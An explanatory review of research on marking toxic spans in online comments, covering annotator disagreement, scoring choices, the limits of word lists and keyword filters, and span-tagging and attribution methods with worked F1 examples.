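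A majority of the five new raters found only 51 of the 87 sampled comments toxic. The other 36 can't have an agreed span, because most raters saw nothing toxic to highlight. If the same share (41%) held for the whole dataset, about 4,500 comments would have no span for this reason alone. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 3,400 to 5,700. Even 3,400 would be most of the 5,000 missing spans, which suggests that implicit toxicity accounts for a minority of them.

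The researchers released every rater's highlights and ticked boxes, so anyone could replace this estimate with an actual count.

### Marking vulgar words and targets separately

The ToxicSpans raters marked everything responsible for the toxicity in one pass. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, divided the work into separate questions. Master's students in data science re-annotated 1,983 Wikipedia comments from an older Jigsaw collection, and most comments were read by four or five students. The researchers left out comments with the most severe labels because they wanted borderline cases.

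Each student labeled a comment as an insult, an incitement to hate or violence, or neither, and the researchers counted the first two as toxic. The students also highlighted vulgar language in any comment and, in comments they found toxic, the target. "Vulgar" covered all language "inappropriate for civilized discourse", so it could include "dumb" as well as swear words. Vulgar spans are close to toxic spans but not identical, because a harmless comment can contain vulgar language.

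| What the students judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Whether the comment is toxic | 0.57 |
| Which words are vulgar | 0.05 |
| Which words name the target | −0.05 |

The students agreed moderately about whole comments and, by this measure, hardly at all about words. But the two low figures are hard to compare with the kappas for ToxicSpans, because Pachinger and colleagues don't specify whether their calculation included words that nobody highlighted. Anna and Ben's kappa, for example, would fall from 0.41 to 0 if it were calculated only on "total clown", the 11 characters that at least one of them highlighted.

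The researchers' manual review of the disputes is more informative. They examined 50 spans that three students had marked as vulgar and two had not:

- 10 were unambiguously vulgar
- 17 were a matter of taste, such as "dumb"
- 15 depended on context, because the same word can be vulgar in one use and harmless in another
- 6 were clearly not vulgar
- 1 was incomprehensible

These published figures add up to 49, so one span is unaccounted for. The categories can also overlap. For example, the researchers wrote that "Stupid" in "Stupid losers" was both a matter of taste and dependent on context, since the writer was addressing a possibly vulnerable group.

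The 15 context-dependent spans are direct evidence that people disagree about words that are offensive only in some contexts. They don't show how common this disagreement is, because the researchers looked only at spans with a three-to-two vote.

Students who disagreed about targets mostly disagreed about where to put the highlight. Of 30 target spans with a three-to-two vote, 29 referred to a target of the toxicity. In 16 cases the comment mentioned the target more than once, and in 7 it had several possible targets. Some students marked the mention nearest to the worst insult, and others marked the first mention in the comment. Two students could therefore agree about who was under attack and still be counted as disagreeing. The same problem affects programs trained to find targets.

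### Insults to things

Pachinger and colleagues also examined 60 comments that three students had found toxic and two had not. In 46, the judgement was subjective, usually because the comment was a borderline insult. In twelve, the toxicity was aimed at something other than a person. In one of these, a Wikipedia editor told another to be quiet and added that it didn't matter whether they were a troll, because "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous".

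The writer attacks the edits and avoids calling the other editor a troll, but "trolling" still describes what that editor was doing. A reader can reasonably take the sentence as harsh criticism of someone's work or as an insult to the person. The same ambiguity may explain some of the empty answer keys in ToxicSpans. One empty key belongs to a comment that proposes a tax on "stupid ideas like yours".

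Pachinger and colleagues conclude that disagreement is especially high when the target isn't human. This is plausible, but finding such targets in 12 of 60 disputed comments (20%) is weak support without knowing how common they are in toxic comments generally. In AustroTox, which uses the same annotation scheme, the share is not much lower: 275 of the 1,818 offensive comments (15%) had only a non-human target. However, AustroTox consists of German-language news comments, so it is only a rough guide to Wikipedia.

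### Mistakes, defensible readings or a vague question?

Careless raters may explain some of the low agreement. In the review of 50 vulgar spans, one side seems to have been wrong in 16 cases. Two students missed 10 unambiguously vulgar spans, and three marked 6 that were clearly not vulgar. Another 32 disputes were about taste or context, and one was incomprehensible.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gives a higher estimate of labelling problems. A model's predictions differed from HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers judged the label problematic in 335 of those cases. They reviewed only those 597 posts, so the result can't show how often the labels are wrong overall. The problems they counted included inconsistent boundaries between "offensive" and "hate speech", which may reflect an unclear definition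 rather than a careless rater. The labels also applied to whole posts rather than individual words.

Other disagreements arise because people read the same comment in different but reasonable ways. Schouten and colleagues asked three experts to describe what English Reddit comments implied, then had them review their disagreements on 47 comments. Depending on the question, the experts had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments. After they corrected errors and accepted answers that were equally true, agreement was at least 72% for every question. One comment about an earthquake in Turkey implied both that Muslim Turks had suffered harm and that President Erdoğan had behaved badly, and the experts had not all described the same implication.

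Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the experts preferred their own reading but recognized the other as valid. At most 9% of the answers to any question were irreconcilable. This is good evidence that annotators can disagree without being careless, but the choice of comments favoured agreement because the experts had already agreed on whether each one was toxic. Much of the disagreement in ToxicSpans begins with that judgment.

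Some differences between raters are also systematic rather than random. *Who and What?* (2026) found that the influence of a text's hateful words on annotators' labels increased with annotators' age. A different mix of ages among the raters could therefore change the majority label.

Raters can also disagree because the instructions leave a choice open. ToxicSpans raters had no rule about whether to include "total" in "total clown", and Pachinger and colleagues' students had no clear rule about which mention of a target to mark. Pachinger and colleagues therefore advise giving clear instructions for marking targets. In the *MUTEX* paper's example, "John has a disgusting mindset", the toxic span is "disgusting mindset", although "mindset" is harmless on its own. If raters were told to mark whole phrases like this, they would highlight "total clown".

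A HateXplain example that Muscato and colleagues reproduce shows how the question people are answering affects the words they mark. The post calls supporters of immigration "idiot liberal progressives". The annotator who classed the post as merely offensive highlighted "idiot", among other words. The two who classed it as hate speech highlighted words such as "immigration" and "islamic" but not "idiot". A majority vote therefore drops the most obvious insult in the post. Both choices look reasonable, since "idiot" makes the post insulting, while the other words connect it to a religion and to immigrants.

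Each of the three explanations accounts for some of the disagreement. People disagree about whether a borderline comment is toxic mostly because more than one reading is defensible. Where they start and end a highlight, and which of several repeated mentions they mark, depends heavily on the instructions. They make plain mistakes in both kinds of judgement, but the reviews suggest that these account for a minority of the disputes.

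### Scoring a program against people who disagree

How to score a program depends on why people disagree. If they disagree because some make mistakes, a majority vote is sensible, since two careful annotators can outvote a careless one. Discussing the disputed cases can improve the answer key further, as *MUTEX* found when it resolved disagreements this way. A program's apparent errors are also worth checking by hand, since the answer key may be wrong.

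If the disagreement reflects defensible readings, a majority vote throws away valid answers. One alternative is the union, which includes every word that any rater highlighted. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses this method. Another is to compare the program with each rater separately and average the scores. The choice can reverse the ranking of two programs, as the invented comment "What a total clown!" shows:

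| Answer key | F1 of a program that marks "clown" | F1 of a program that marks "total clown" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: "clown" | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Union: "total clown" | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Average over the three raters | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The program that recognizes the intensifier as part of the insult loses more than a third of its score under the majority vote. It scores higher under the union, but the union also includes every careless highlight and tends to grow as researchers add raters. Averaging avoids both extremes, though it still favours the reading that most raters share.

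Researchers can also keep the votes as graded values, so that "total" counts 1/3 and "clown" counts 1. Muscato and colleagues trained models on majority votes, unions and graded votes, and concluded that the softer methods generally worked better. With one training method, though, the result depended on the dataset. The best graded version matched the human highlights slightly better than the majority version in HateXplain (F1 of 0.68 against 0.65), but worse in HateBRXplain (0.66 against 0.75), where annotators agreed more.

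When the instructions are unclear, combining the raters' votes can't fully fix the data, because nobody knows what the raters would have marked under a clear rule. Researchers can still reduce the problem by giving partial credit for answers that nearly match, as Atil and colleagues did when measuring agreement between their annotators.

Under any of these explanations, comments with no agreed span need to be scored separately. Marking nothing earns full credit on them, so a program that never marked a word would average about 0.45 on ToxicSpans, while the best program in the 2022 paper averaged 0.63. Separate scores would show whether a program can find toxic words or has mostly learned when to mark nothing.

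Removing disputed comments is a simpler solution, but it can make the test too easy. Pachinger and colleagues discarded comments that two students had found toxic and two or three had not, and alpha for whole comments rose from 0.57 to 0.64. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the discarded comments probably include many whose toxicity depends on context.

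## Why can a list of toxic words not handle them?

A word list treats a word the same way in every sentence. It can't mark "troll" in "you pathetic troll" and also leave it unmarked in "The troll lives under the bridge". Even so, a list of only 119 words came within six points of the best program in the 2021 competition, a result that depends as much on the competition's comments as on the list.

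### How people build the lists

Experts who write a list by hand need no labelled comments, but they have to guess how often a word is harmless in practice. Many entries in published lists have harmless uses. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) merged nine lists into 21,263 entries and discarded plurals, very short words and words without a usable Wiktionary entry. Of the 6,696 words left, at least 2,503 (37%) had both a neutral sense and one that Wiktionary tags as derogatory or offensive. Some of the neutral senses are probably rare.

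A second method uses the words that annotators highlighted. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *UniParma at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, calculated a toxicity ratio for each word w in the competition's training comments:

toxicity ratio(w) = (times w was labelled toxic) / (total times w occurs)

The ratio was 0.88 for "hypocrite", 0.84 for "idiot" and 0.78 for "stupid". A program lists the words whose ratio reaches a chosen threshold. Karimi and colleagues also required a minimum frequency, because a word that occurs once and happens to be highlighted has a ratio of 1.

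The ratio is an imperfect measure of how often a word is an insult. "Idiot" is rarely harmless, yet about one use in six has no toxic label. Some of those uses are probably insults that the annotators missed or that did not get a majority vote for the toxic label.

The third method needs only comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless as a whole. Such labels are much cheaper, since Pavlopoulos and colleagues estimate that marking spans costs about three times as much. Rusert scored each word with a smoothed frequency ratio:

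sc(u, a) = (count(u, D_a) + λ) / (Σ count(u, D_a′) + λ)

Here u is the word, a is the label of interest ("toxic"), and D_a is the set of texts with that label. Count(u, D_a) is the number of times u occurs in those texts. The sum Σ runs over every other label a′, so with only two labels the sum is the word's count in harmless texts. The constant λ prevents division by zero and lowers the scores of rare words that occur only in toxic texts. Rusert listed a word if its score was at least 5.

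Suppose λ is 1. A word that occurs 49 times in toxic texts and 9 times in harmless ones scores 50/10 = 5, so it goes on the list. A word that occurs 3 times in toxic texts and never in harmless ones scores 4/1 = 4, so it doesn't.

This method raises a word's score whenever the word appears in a toxic text, even if the word isn't what makes the text toxic. In "You are a troll and your article is rubbish", the word "article" gains as much as "troll", and only its frequent use in harmless texts keeps it off the list. The formula also compares raw counts, so if a collection had five times as much toxic text as harmless text, even "the" would score about 5. The performance of Rusert's lists depended heavily on the collection they were built from, with F1 scores from 8.0 to 45.5 out of 100 on the same test comments.

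### Why no threshold solves the problem

Suppose that "troll" occurs 100 times in a collection of comments and is an insult in 40 of them. Its toxicity ratio is 0.40, if the annotators labelled every use correctly. A program can then do one of two things:

| Decision | Insults found | Harmless uses flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List "troll" | 40 of 40 | 60 | 100% | 40% |
| Leave it out | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

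A threshold of 0.40 or lower puts the word on the list, and a higher one leaves it out. No threshold can separate the 40 insults from the 60 harmless uses, because all 100 occurrences have the same score. More training data would only make the 0.40 estimate more precise.

If a share r of a word's uses are insults, a list that includes the word misclassifies 1 − r of its uses, and a list that omits it misclassifies r. The lowest possible error rate is the smaller of the two, which is 40% for "troll" in this example but only 2% for a word that is an insult 98% of the time. This limit matters most for words whose uses are evenly split between insulting and harmless, and hardly at all for words like "idiot".

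Whether to list "troll" depends on how bad each kind of error is. Leaving it out misses 40 insults, while listing it causes 60 false alarms, so a moderator who considers a missed insult more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm should list it. Either way, the moderator still has to accept one kind of error.

Adding up the scores of all the words in a comment helps when the comment contains other insulting words, such as "pathetic" in "you pathetic troll". But "He is a pig" and "It is a pig" would get the same total unless the list also scored pronouns, and a pronoun's score would then affect every other sentence containing it.

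Another option is to list phrases. "Pathetic troll" is a much safer entry than "troll", but it misses "miserable troll", and people can always combine words in new ways. Short phrases can be ambiguous too. The entry "you troll" would match "Did you troll for salmon?"

A lexicon could also store several senses for each word. Franzese and colleagues did this for 19 everyday words that have acquired insulting uses, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". Their lexicon contains 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. This gives a program better information, but the program still has to use the rest of the sentence to choose the right sense.

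### How well the lists scored

Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected the F1 scores of the word lists that teams tried in the 2021 competition, and the two lists by Karimi and colleagues can be added to these. *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning program. The same team also made the best list, using the same ratio as Karimi and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5.

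| Where the words came from | F1 |
|---|---|
| Published list of 551 abusive words | 33.07 |
| Experts' list combined with words from marked spans | 40.86 |
| Rusert's frequency ratio | 41.55 |
| Words from marked spans | 41.61 |
| Published list of 2,989 abusive words | 50.98 |
| Karimi and colleagues, 10 words with a ratio of at least 0.7 | 51.75 |
| Orthrus, a public toxicity lexicon | 61.07 |
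| Karimi and colleagues, words with a ratio of at least 0.4 | 62.79 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 119 words | 64.98 |
| Winning program, which combined three language models | 70.83 |

The choice of words matters far more than the length of the list. Ten words from the competition's own training data beat a published list of 2,989. The table also suggests that setting a threshold for including words helps a great deal. Zhu and colleagues' list, which scored 64.98, and the list that scored 41.61 both drew on words inside marked spans, but Zhu and colleagues kept only the words that annotators had marked more often than not.

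Without a threshold, one highlight of "piece of crap" can put "of" on the list. This probably explains why a simple look-up did poorly in the 2022 ToxicSpans experiments by Pavlopoulos and colleagues. The look-up marked every word seen inside any training span and scored 41.0, below the roughly 45 that a program would get for marking nothing and far below the best program's 63.0.

A second look-up used words from the highlighted passages of HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. It scored 10.6, barely above the 7.3 for marking words at random. Its recall of 43.7 was close to the first look-up's 48.7, but its precision was only 7.1, against 39.1. The bigger problem seems to be that it marked a lot of harmless text, as would happen if annotators had highlighted many ordinary words such as "immigration". Pavlopoulos and colleagues take the low score as a sign that toxicity is a broader problem than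 hate speech, but a list that was merely too narrow should have missed most of the toxic text.

The paper concludes from both results that look-up fails because the meaning of toxic words depends on context. That is true of words like "troll", but the experiment is weak evidence for it. A look-up without a threshold would perform badly even if every word had only one meaning, because harmless words like "of" would still be on the list.

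### What the high scores imply about the benchmark

Lists do well in the competition because a few explicit insults make up much of what the annotators marked. The most common spans in the training data, such as "stupid" and "idiot", occur hundreds of times. A program that matches these words can find many of the spans without using the rest of the sentence. The ten-word list of Karimi and colleagues consisted almost entirely of such terms, including "stupid", "idiot", "moron", "scum" and their variants. Part of its score also came from marking nothing in comments with no agreed span.

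The winning program beat the 119-word list because it found more of the toxic text. Its average recall was 89.66, compared with 82.22 for the list. The list had slightly better precision, at 76.71 compared with 75.01.

The six-point gap is small partly because the competition contains few cases in which context decides the answer, so it doesn't measure the value of context in general. A program could learn to separate the two uses of "troll" perfectly and hardly improve its total score, because mistakes on rare words have little effect on an average dominated by common insults. A separate score for words that are toxic only in some uses would be much more informative.

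The benchmark also makes lists look more precise than they would be on a real website. It contains only toxic comments, so it has few discussions of farm animals or folk tales. If the 100 uses of "troll" in the example all came from toxic comments, and harmless comments on the same site contained another 300, the precision of listing the word would fall from 40% to 10%.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues recognized this limit and described two larger versions of ToxicSpans. One adds an equal number of harmless comments, and the other has 40 harmless comments for every toxic one, a ratio closer to that of real traffic.

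### Why adding related words made the best list worse

Zhu and colleagues tried to raise the recall of their list by adding words related to those already on it. They added synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Separately, they tried GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that occur near it, and added the words whose numbers were most similar to those of the listed words.

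| List | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 119 | 76.71 | 82.22 | 64.98 |
| With WordNet synonyms | 231 | 72.56 | 84.05 | 64.09 |
| With GloVe neighbours | 186 | 73.98 | 83.34 | 64.19 |

Each figure is an average over comments, so a row's F1 is not the harmonic mean of its precision and recall.

Adding synonyms from WordNet nearly doubled the list but raised recall by less than two points, while precision fell by more than four. Zhu and colleagues conclude that many of the synonyms were not toxic. A synonym can match a different sense of an insulting word, as "mute" does when "dumb" means unable to speak. GloVe has a related weakness, because it gives each word a single list of numbers for all its senses. It also gives similar numbers to words that occur in similar sentences, even if they are not equally insulting.

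A longer list can perform better. Of the two published lists in the earlier table, the 2,989-word list had lower precision than the 551-word list (66.22 against 75.13) but much higher recall (72.01 against 44.47), and its F1 was almost 18 points higher. The shorter list presumably lacked some of the common insults. Once a list contains the common insults, as the 119-word list did, the remaining candidates are mostly rare insults, which add little recall, and words with frequent harmless uses, which lower precision.

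### Where people still use word lists

Developers still use word lists mainly because they take little computing power to run on very large amounts of text. One major use is cleaning the web pages used to train language models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls toxic keyword dictionaries a popular way to filter such data and gives the example of C4, a widely used collection of web text whose makers filtered it with the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words".

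It is hard to tell how common word-list filtering is. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets. It classed three models or datasets as filtered by word lists or other fixed rules, and four as filtered by toxicity classifiers. For another ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, the reports mentioned no method of filtering harmful text.

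Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested two lists on web pages from 2024. They found sentences that mention a person with a Wikidata entry, then removed every sentence containing a listed word. The list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A list of hate speech terms removed less than 1% for every group. They didn't measure how many of the removed sentences were harmless, and some were probably about pornography, which the C4 list is meant to catch.

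Some of the most frequent matches also have harmless uses. The top five for the C4 list included "sex" and "dick", which is also a man's name. The top five for the hate speech list included "slave", "married to" and "of white", which are common in ordinary biography and history.

Some developers try to limit the damage by measuring what share of a page's words are on the list. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, trained a German and English language model on web text and discarded pages in which more than 0.5% of the words were listed. In the batch they published figures for, this step removed 0.9% of the pages left by the earlier filters. They chose a percentage so that one swear word would not get a whole page discarded. This works for long pages, but in any text shorter than 200 words, one listed word already exceeds 0.5%. Most online comments are that short,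 so for comments the rule would be almost as strict as banning every listed word.

Other developers use lists in ways that make a false alarm less costly:

- The makers of the web collection that *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) examines flag pages that match a profanity list, which lets later users decide what to do with them.
- *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search tool that looks up listed words in a language model's training data, to find out how much harmful text is there.
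- The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) applied lists of banned words to the addresses of web pages and not to their text.

The trade-off between recall and precision also appears when the unwanted text isn't toxic. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a list of terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" to find and remove stories and discussions about AI systems turning against people. The aim was to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. The finished list also caught technical documents and essays on subjects such as software, biology and the military.

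Lists also screen live services. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI in force since November 2025, names keywords as one way to filter training data and check what users type. For models that run on a user's own device, it requires keyword libraries or similar technology to check the output. Its reference method for safety assessments calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly, that covers political content, discrimination and obscenity. Frequent updates help a list keep up with new insults, but when a new insult is an everyday word, as "snowflake" was, adding it also flags the word's ordinary uses.

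## Why do span-level classifiers miss words that the phrase makes toxic?

A span-level classifier can use the whole sentence, so unlike a word list, it could mark "troll" in "you pathetic troll" and leave it unmarked in a folk tale. But Rusert's program marked only "pathetic", in large part because Rusert trained it without any marked spans. Programs trained on marked spans have found the whole phrase, though they still make mistakes with longer and rarer phrases.

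### Tagging each word

Most teams in the 2021 competition trained a program to tag words. In the usual scheme, B means the first word of a toxic span, I means a later word in the span, and O means a word outside it. The correct tags for "you pathetic troll" are O, B and I. The program then marks everything from the start of the B word to the end of the last I word, including the space between them.

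The tags usually come from a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a contextual embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the token as used in that sentence. "Troll" therefore gets different numbers after "you pathetic" than before "lives under the bridge". A final layer turns the numbers into a score for each tag, and training adjusts the whole model until its tags resemble the annotators' spans.

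If the program chooses each tag separately, the tags may not fit together. The sequence O, O, I, for example, continues a span that never began. Many programs therefore add a conditional random field (CRF), which scores the whole sequence y of tags:

score(y) = Σ [emission(yₜ, hₜ) + transition(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

The sum runs over all the words. The emission score measures how well tag yₜ fits a word with embedding hₜ, and the transition score measures how well the tag follows the previous one. Suppose "troll" has an emission score of 1.0 for O and 0.8 for I. From these scores alone, it would get O. But if moving from B to I adds 0.5 and moving from B to O adds nothing, the total is 1.3 for I and 1.0 for O, so "troll" joins the span that starts with "pathetic".

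*MUTEX*, the Urdu study, used a CRF to eliminate invalid label sequences, which had made up 8.3% of predictions. F1 rose only from 58.7 to 60.0 out of 100. The gain was largest for multi-word insults such as "shameless man", where a tagger without the CRF could mark "man" alone.

### Predicting where a span starts and ends

Another method borrows from programs that answer questions by quoting a passage. Chhablani, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, used the single word "offense" as the question and the toxic span as the answer. Their program gives every token one score for starting a span and another for ending one. These invented scores show how it works:

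| Word | Start score | End score |
|---|---|---|
| "you" | −2 | −3 |
| "pathetic" | 3 | 1 |
| "troll" | 0 | 3 |

A candidate's score is the start score of its first word plus the end score of its last word. "Pathetic troll" scores 3 + 3 = 6, "pathetic" scores 4, "troll" scores 3, and the whole phrase scores 1. The program marks every candidate that scores above a threshold, which the researchers choose using comments set aside for that purpose. With a threshold of 5, it marks only "pathetic troll".

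This method marks everything between the two ends, which helps with phrases like "piece of crap" but can join separate insults. In "Stupid is as stupid does", the annotators marked each "stupid" separately, but the program marked "Stupid is as stupid". A RoBERTa tagger marked that comment correctly.

Chhablani and colleagues also ran both methods on "See a shrink you pathetic troll". Their start-and-end program used SpanBERT, a version of BERT pretrained by hiding runs of neighbouring words, and marked exactly "pathetic troll". The RoBERTa tagger marked both words but not the space between them, because it labelled each token as toxic or harmless without B and I tags.

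### Extracting words from a post-level classifier

Developers can also find toxic words without any marked spans. They train a classifier on comments labelled toxic or harmless as a whole, then estimate which words led it to label a comment toxic. Suppose that a classifier gives these scores and calls a text toxic at 0.5 or above:

| Text | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| "you pathetic troll" | 0.95 |
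| "you pathetic" | 0.90 |
| "you troll" | 0.40 |
| "you" | 0.10 |

The simplest method is deletion. Rusert's version removes each word in turn, measures how far the toxicity score falls, and puts the word back. Here the score falls by 0.55 without "pathetic" and by 0.05 without "troll". The program marks the word whose removal lowers the score most, deletes it permanently, and scores the remaining text. "You troll" scores 0.40, which no longer counts as toxic, so the program stops without marking "troll".

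SHAP averages a word's contribution over every possible order of adding the words. "Troll" raises the score by 0.30 when added to "you" and by 0.05 when added to "you pathetic", so its average contribution is 0.175. The average for "pathetic" is 0.675.

LIME makes many copies of the comment with random words missing, scores them all, and fits a formula in which each word adds a fixed amount to the score. If the four texts above counted equally, LIME would also give 0.675 and 0.175. But it gives more weight to copies close to the original, which lowers the figure for "troll" towards 0.05.

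Some classifiers use attention, which gives each word a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the classifier combines the words in those proportions before classifying the text. Rusert's program marks each word whose weight is above average. If the weights were 0.10 for "you", 0.60 for "pathetic" and 0.30 for "troll", the program would mark only "pathetic", because the average would be 0.33.

"Troll" ranks below "pathetic" under all four methods, so the threshold determines whether the program marks it. In the deletion example, "pathetic" alone raises the score almost to its maximum, which leaves little for "troll" to add. A post-level classifier can label a post correctly from one strong clue, but annotators mark every word they consider part of the insult. Taggers avoid this problem because they are trained on posts in which each word has its own label.

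### What a missed word costs

Let G be the set of character positions in the answer key and A the set that the program marked. Precision is then |A ∩ G| / |A| and recall is |A ∩ G| / |G|, so F1 simplifies to:

F1 = 2|A ∩ G| / (|A| + |G|)

Marking only "rubbish" in "total rubbish" therefore scores 2 × 7 / (7 + 13) = 0.70. The same calculation gives these scores:

| Answer key | What the program marks | Calculation | F1 |
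|---|---|---|---|
| "pathetic troll" | "pathetic" | 16/22 | 0.73 |
| "pathetic troll" | "troll" | 10/19 | 0.53 |
| "pathetic troll" | both words without the space | 26/27 | 0.96 |
| "pathetic troll" | the whole six-word comment | 28/46 | 0.61 |
| "piece of crap" | "crap" | 8/17 | 0.47 |
| "piece of crap" | "piece" and "crap" | 18/22 | 0.82 |
| no agreed span | anything at all | – | 0 |

The penalty for missing a word depends on the word's length, not on how much it contributes to the insult. If one comment in 50 contained a phrase like "total rubbish" and a program always left out "total", its score would fall by only 0.6 points out of 100. Developers who want to win a competition scored this way therefore have little reason to work on these words.

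### Rusert's error analysis

Rusert's best single program marked a word only if both attention and deletion selected it, so it missed any word that either method missed. It scored 50.7, compared with 50.1 for attention alone and 38.3 for deletion alone. He then randomly sampled 100 texts in which this program had missed toxic spans and 100 in which it had marked harmless text. A text could contain several kinds of error or none of the main ones.

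| Problem | Texts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Missed spans** | |
| Marks in the wrong character positions | 75 |
| Words overshadowed by more toxic ones | 25 |
| Words that are part of a toxic phrase | 8 |
| Non-standard words, such as "URStupid" | 2 |
| **False marks** | |
| Toxic words used in a harmless way | 30 |
| Marks in the wrong character positions | 23 |
| Unclear why the answer key treats the text as harmless | 22 |
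| Harmless words that often occurred in toxic training texts | 19 |

The most common problem arose when the program converted its chosen words back into positions in the original text, which it had cleaned up before processing. In one comment, it correctly picked out "dumb" in "dumb things" but marked the first four letters of "things" instead. Better code would fix errors like this without improving how the program handles context.

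In an overshadowing error, the program marked "stupid" and "fool" but missed "poser" in "The guy is a total poser and a fool". Rusert attributes this to the stronger words receiving more attention. He gives "total rubbish" and "pathetic troll" as examples of the phrase category, but "pathetic" could equally be overshadowing "troll". Together, the two categories affect at most 33 of the 100 texts.

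The "pathetic troll" example is good evidence that extracting words from a post-level classifier can leave out part of an insult. Both of Chhablani and colleagues' programs, which were trained on spans, found the two words, so the example doesn't show that such programs have the same problem. The program in *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu, 2021) also found them, and the paper lists "pathetic troll" among the expressions the program had learned.

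"Pathetic" is a strong clue right next to "troll", so those successes do not show that the programs handle "troll" correctly in general. Paraschiv and colleagues include the comment "Rabidly anti-Canadian troll" in their examples of disagreement between their program and the annotators.

Chhablani and colleagues also estimated that, in "See a shrink you pathetic troll", the word "shrink" influenced SpanBERT's output more than "pathetic troll" did. SpanBERT may have used the advice to see a psychiatrist as evidence of an insult, much as a human reader would, but such estimates don't reliably show how a model reaches its answer.

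### How the methods scored

Programs trained on marked spans did much better in the competition. The scores below come from the overview by Pavlopoulos and colleagues. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that processes a text one word at a time.

| Program | Trained on marked spans | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning program by Zhu and colleagues | yes | 70.83 |
| RoBERTa tagger with a CRF | yes | 69.89 |
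| BERT classifier with SHAP | no | 59.87 |
| Support vector machine with LIME | no | 59.21 |
| Logistic regression with LIME | no | 58.88 |
| Rusert's LSTM with attention | no | 50.07 |
| Rusert's LSTM with deletion | no | 38.29 |
| Random marks | no | 12.22 |

The best extraction method scored below the best word list and almost eight points below the median of all 91 teams, which was 67.58. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines typically give each word a fixed weight, so with LIME they behave much like a lexicon. BERT can use context, but it beat them by a point or less.

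Tagging scored slightly higher than predicting starts and ends when Chhablani and colleagues tried both with the same language models. The scores were 67.8 against 66.6 with BERT, 68.3 against 66.7 with RoBERTa and 68.6 against 65.6 with SpanBERT. Their start-and-end program learned from one span at a time, even when a comment had several. When they trained it on all of a comment's spans at once, the scores fell to between 50.8 and 54.1.

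The winning team, Zhu and colleagues, combined two taggers with one start-and-end program and kept each character that at least two of the three had marked. The start-and-end program was slightly better on comments with a single span, while tagging was clearly better on comments with several. The two methods made different mistakes, which is probably why a simple vote was enough to win.

### Long phrases and comments with no agreed span

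Most teams had difficulty with long spans. Short spans usually consist of a common swear word or insult, which a program can learn as a single item, while longer ones are rarer and depend more on context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that many programs tended to leave out words like "of" and "and", even inside phrases like "piece of crap". Most training spans were single words, so programs had few examples showing that a harmless word can belong to a toxic span.

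Comments with no agreed span lowered the teams' scores far more. They made up about 6% of the training data but 20% of the test data, so programs had learned to predict a toxic span in nearly every comment. The program by Paraschiv and colleagues, for example, had a recall of 85.54% but a precision of only 65.74%.

The classifier marked text as toxic in 295 of the 394 test comments (75%) that had no toxic span in the answer key. These errors alone lowered its final score by 14.75 points, to 65.73. Its average on comments that did have a span works out to about 76.

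Some of these marks were reasonable, and Paraschiv and colleagues describe the labels in some of their examples as subjective. The same problem occurs within phrases. One long comment in the test set ends by calling an author "so dumb and ignorant", but the answer key contains only "dumb". A program that marks "dumb and ignorant" scores 0.38 on that comment.

Over-marking also affected other taggers. Chhablani and colleagues saved three versions of their RoBERTa tagger from different points in training. Keeping only the characters that all three marked scored 68.95, compared with 67.65 for keeping those that any of them marked.

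Marking too many words and missing part of a phrase may partly have the same cause. Paraschiv and colleagues' program marked "stupid", "dumb" and "crap" throughout the test data because these words were common in the training spans. A program that relies heavily on how often a word was labelled toxic in training will mark "stupid" too often and "total" too rarely.

### Why the better classifier located words less well

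A classifier can recognize toxic comments well and still be poor at finding the toxic words in them. In a 2022 study, Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on comments labelled only as a whole, then used attention to mark the toxic words.

| Classifier | Classifying comments (AUC) | Locating toxic words (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.1 | 49.1 |
| LSTM | 90.9 | 57.7 |

AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, given here as a percentage. BERT's AUC was five points higher, but it was almost nine points worse at finding the toxic words.

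The problem is more likely to be attention than the information in BERT, because a BERT tagger trained on marked spans scored 59.7 on the same data. In the LSTM classifier, attention sets how much each word counts just before the final decision. BERT has many sets of attention weights in successive layers, and the researchers averaged those in the last layer. By then, the numbers at each position already combine information from the whole comment, so a high weight at the position of "troll" may not mean that the word "troll" mattered.

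Evidence from Chinese supports this explanation. In *ToxiTrace*, Li, Shou and colleagues (2026) used several methods to extract toxic words from a single RoBERTa classifier. Attention gave an F1 of 33.2, LIME 47.9, and integrated gradients 49.9. Integrated gradients estimates a word's influence by gradually changing the input from a blank text to the real one. Since the classifier didn't change, the differences must come from the methods.

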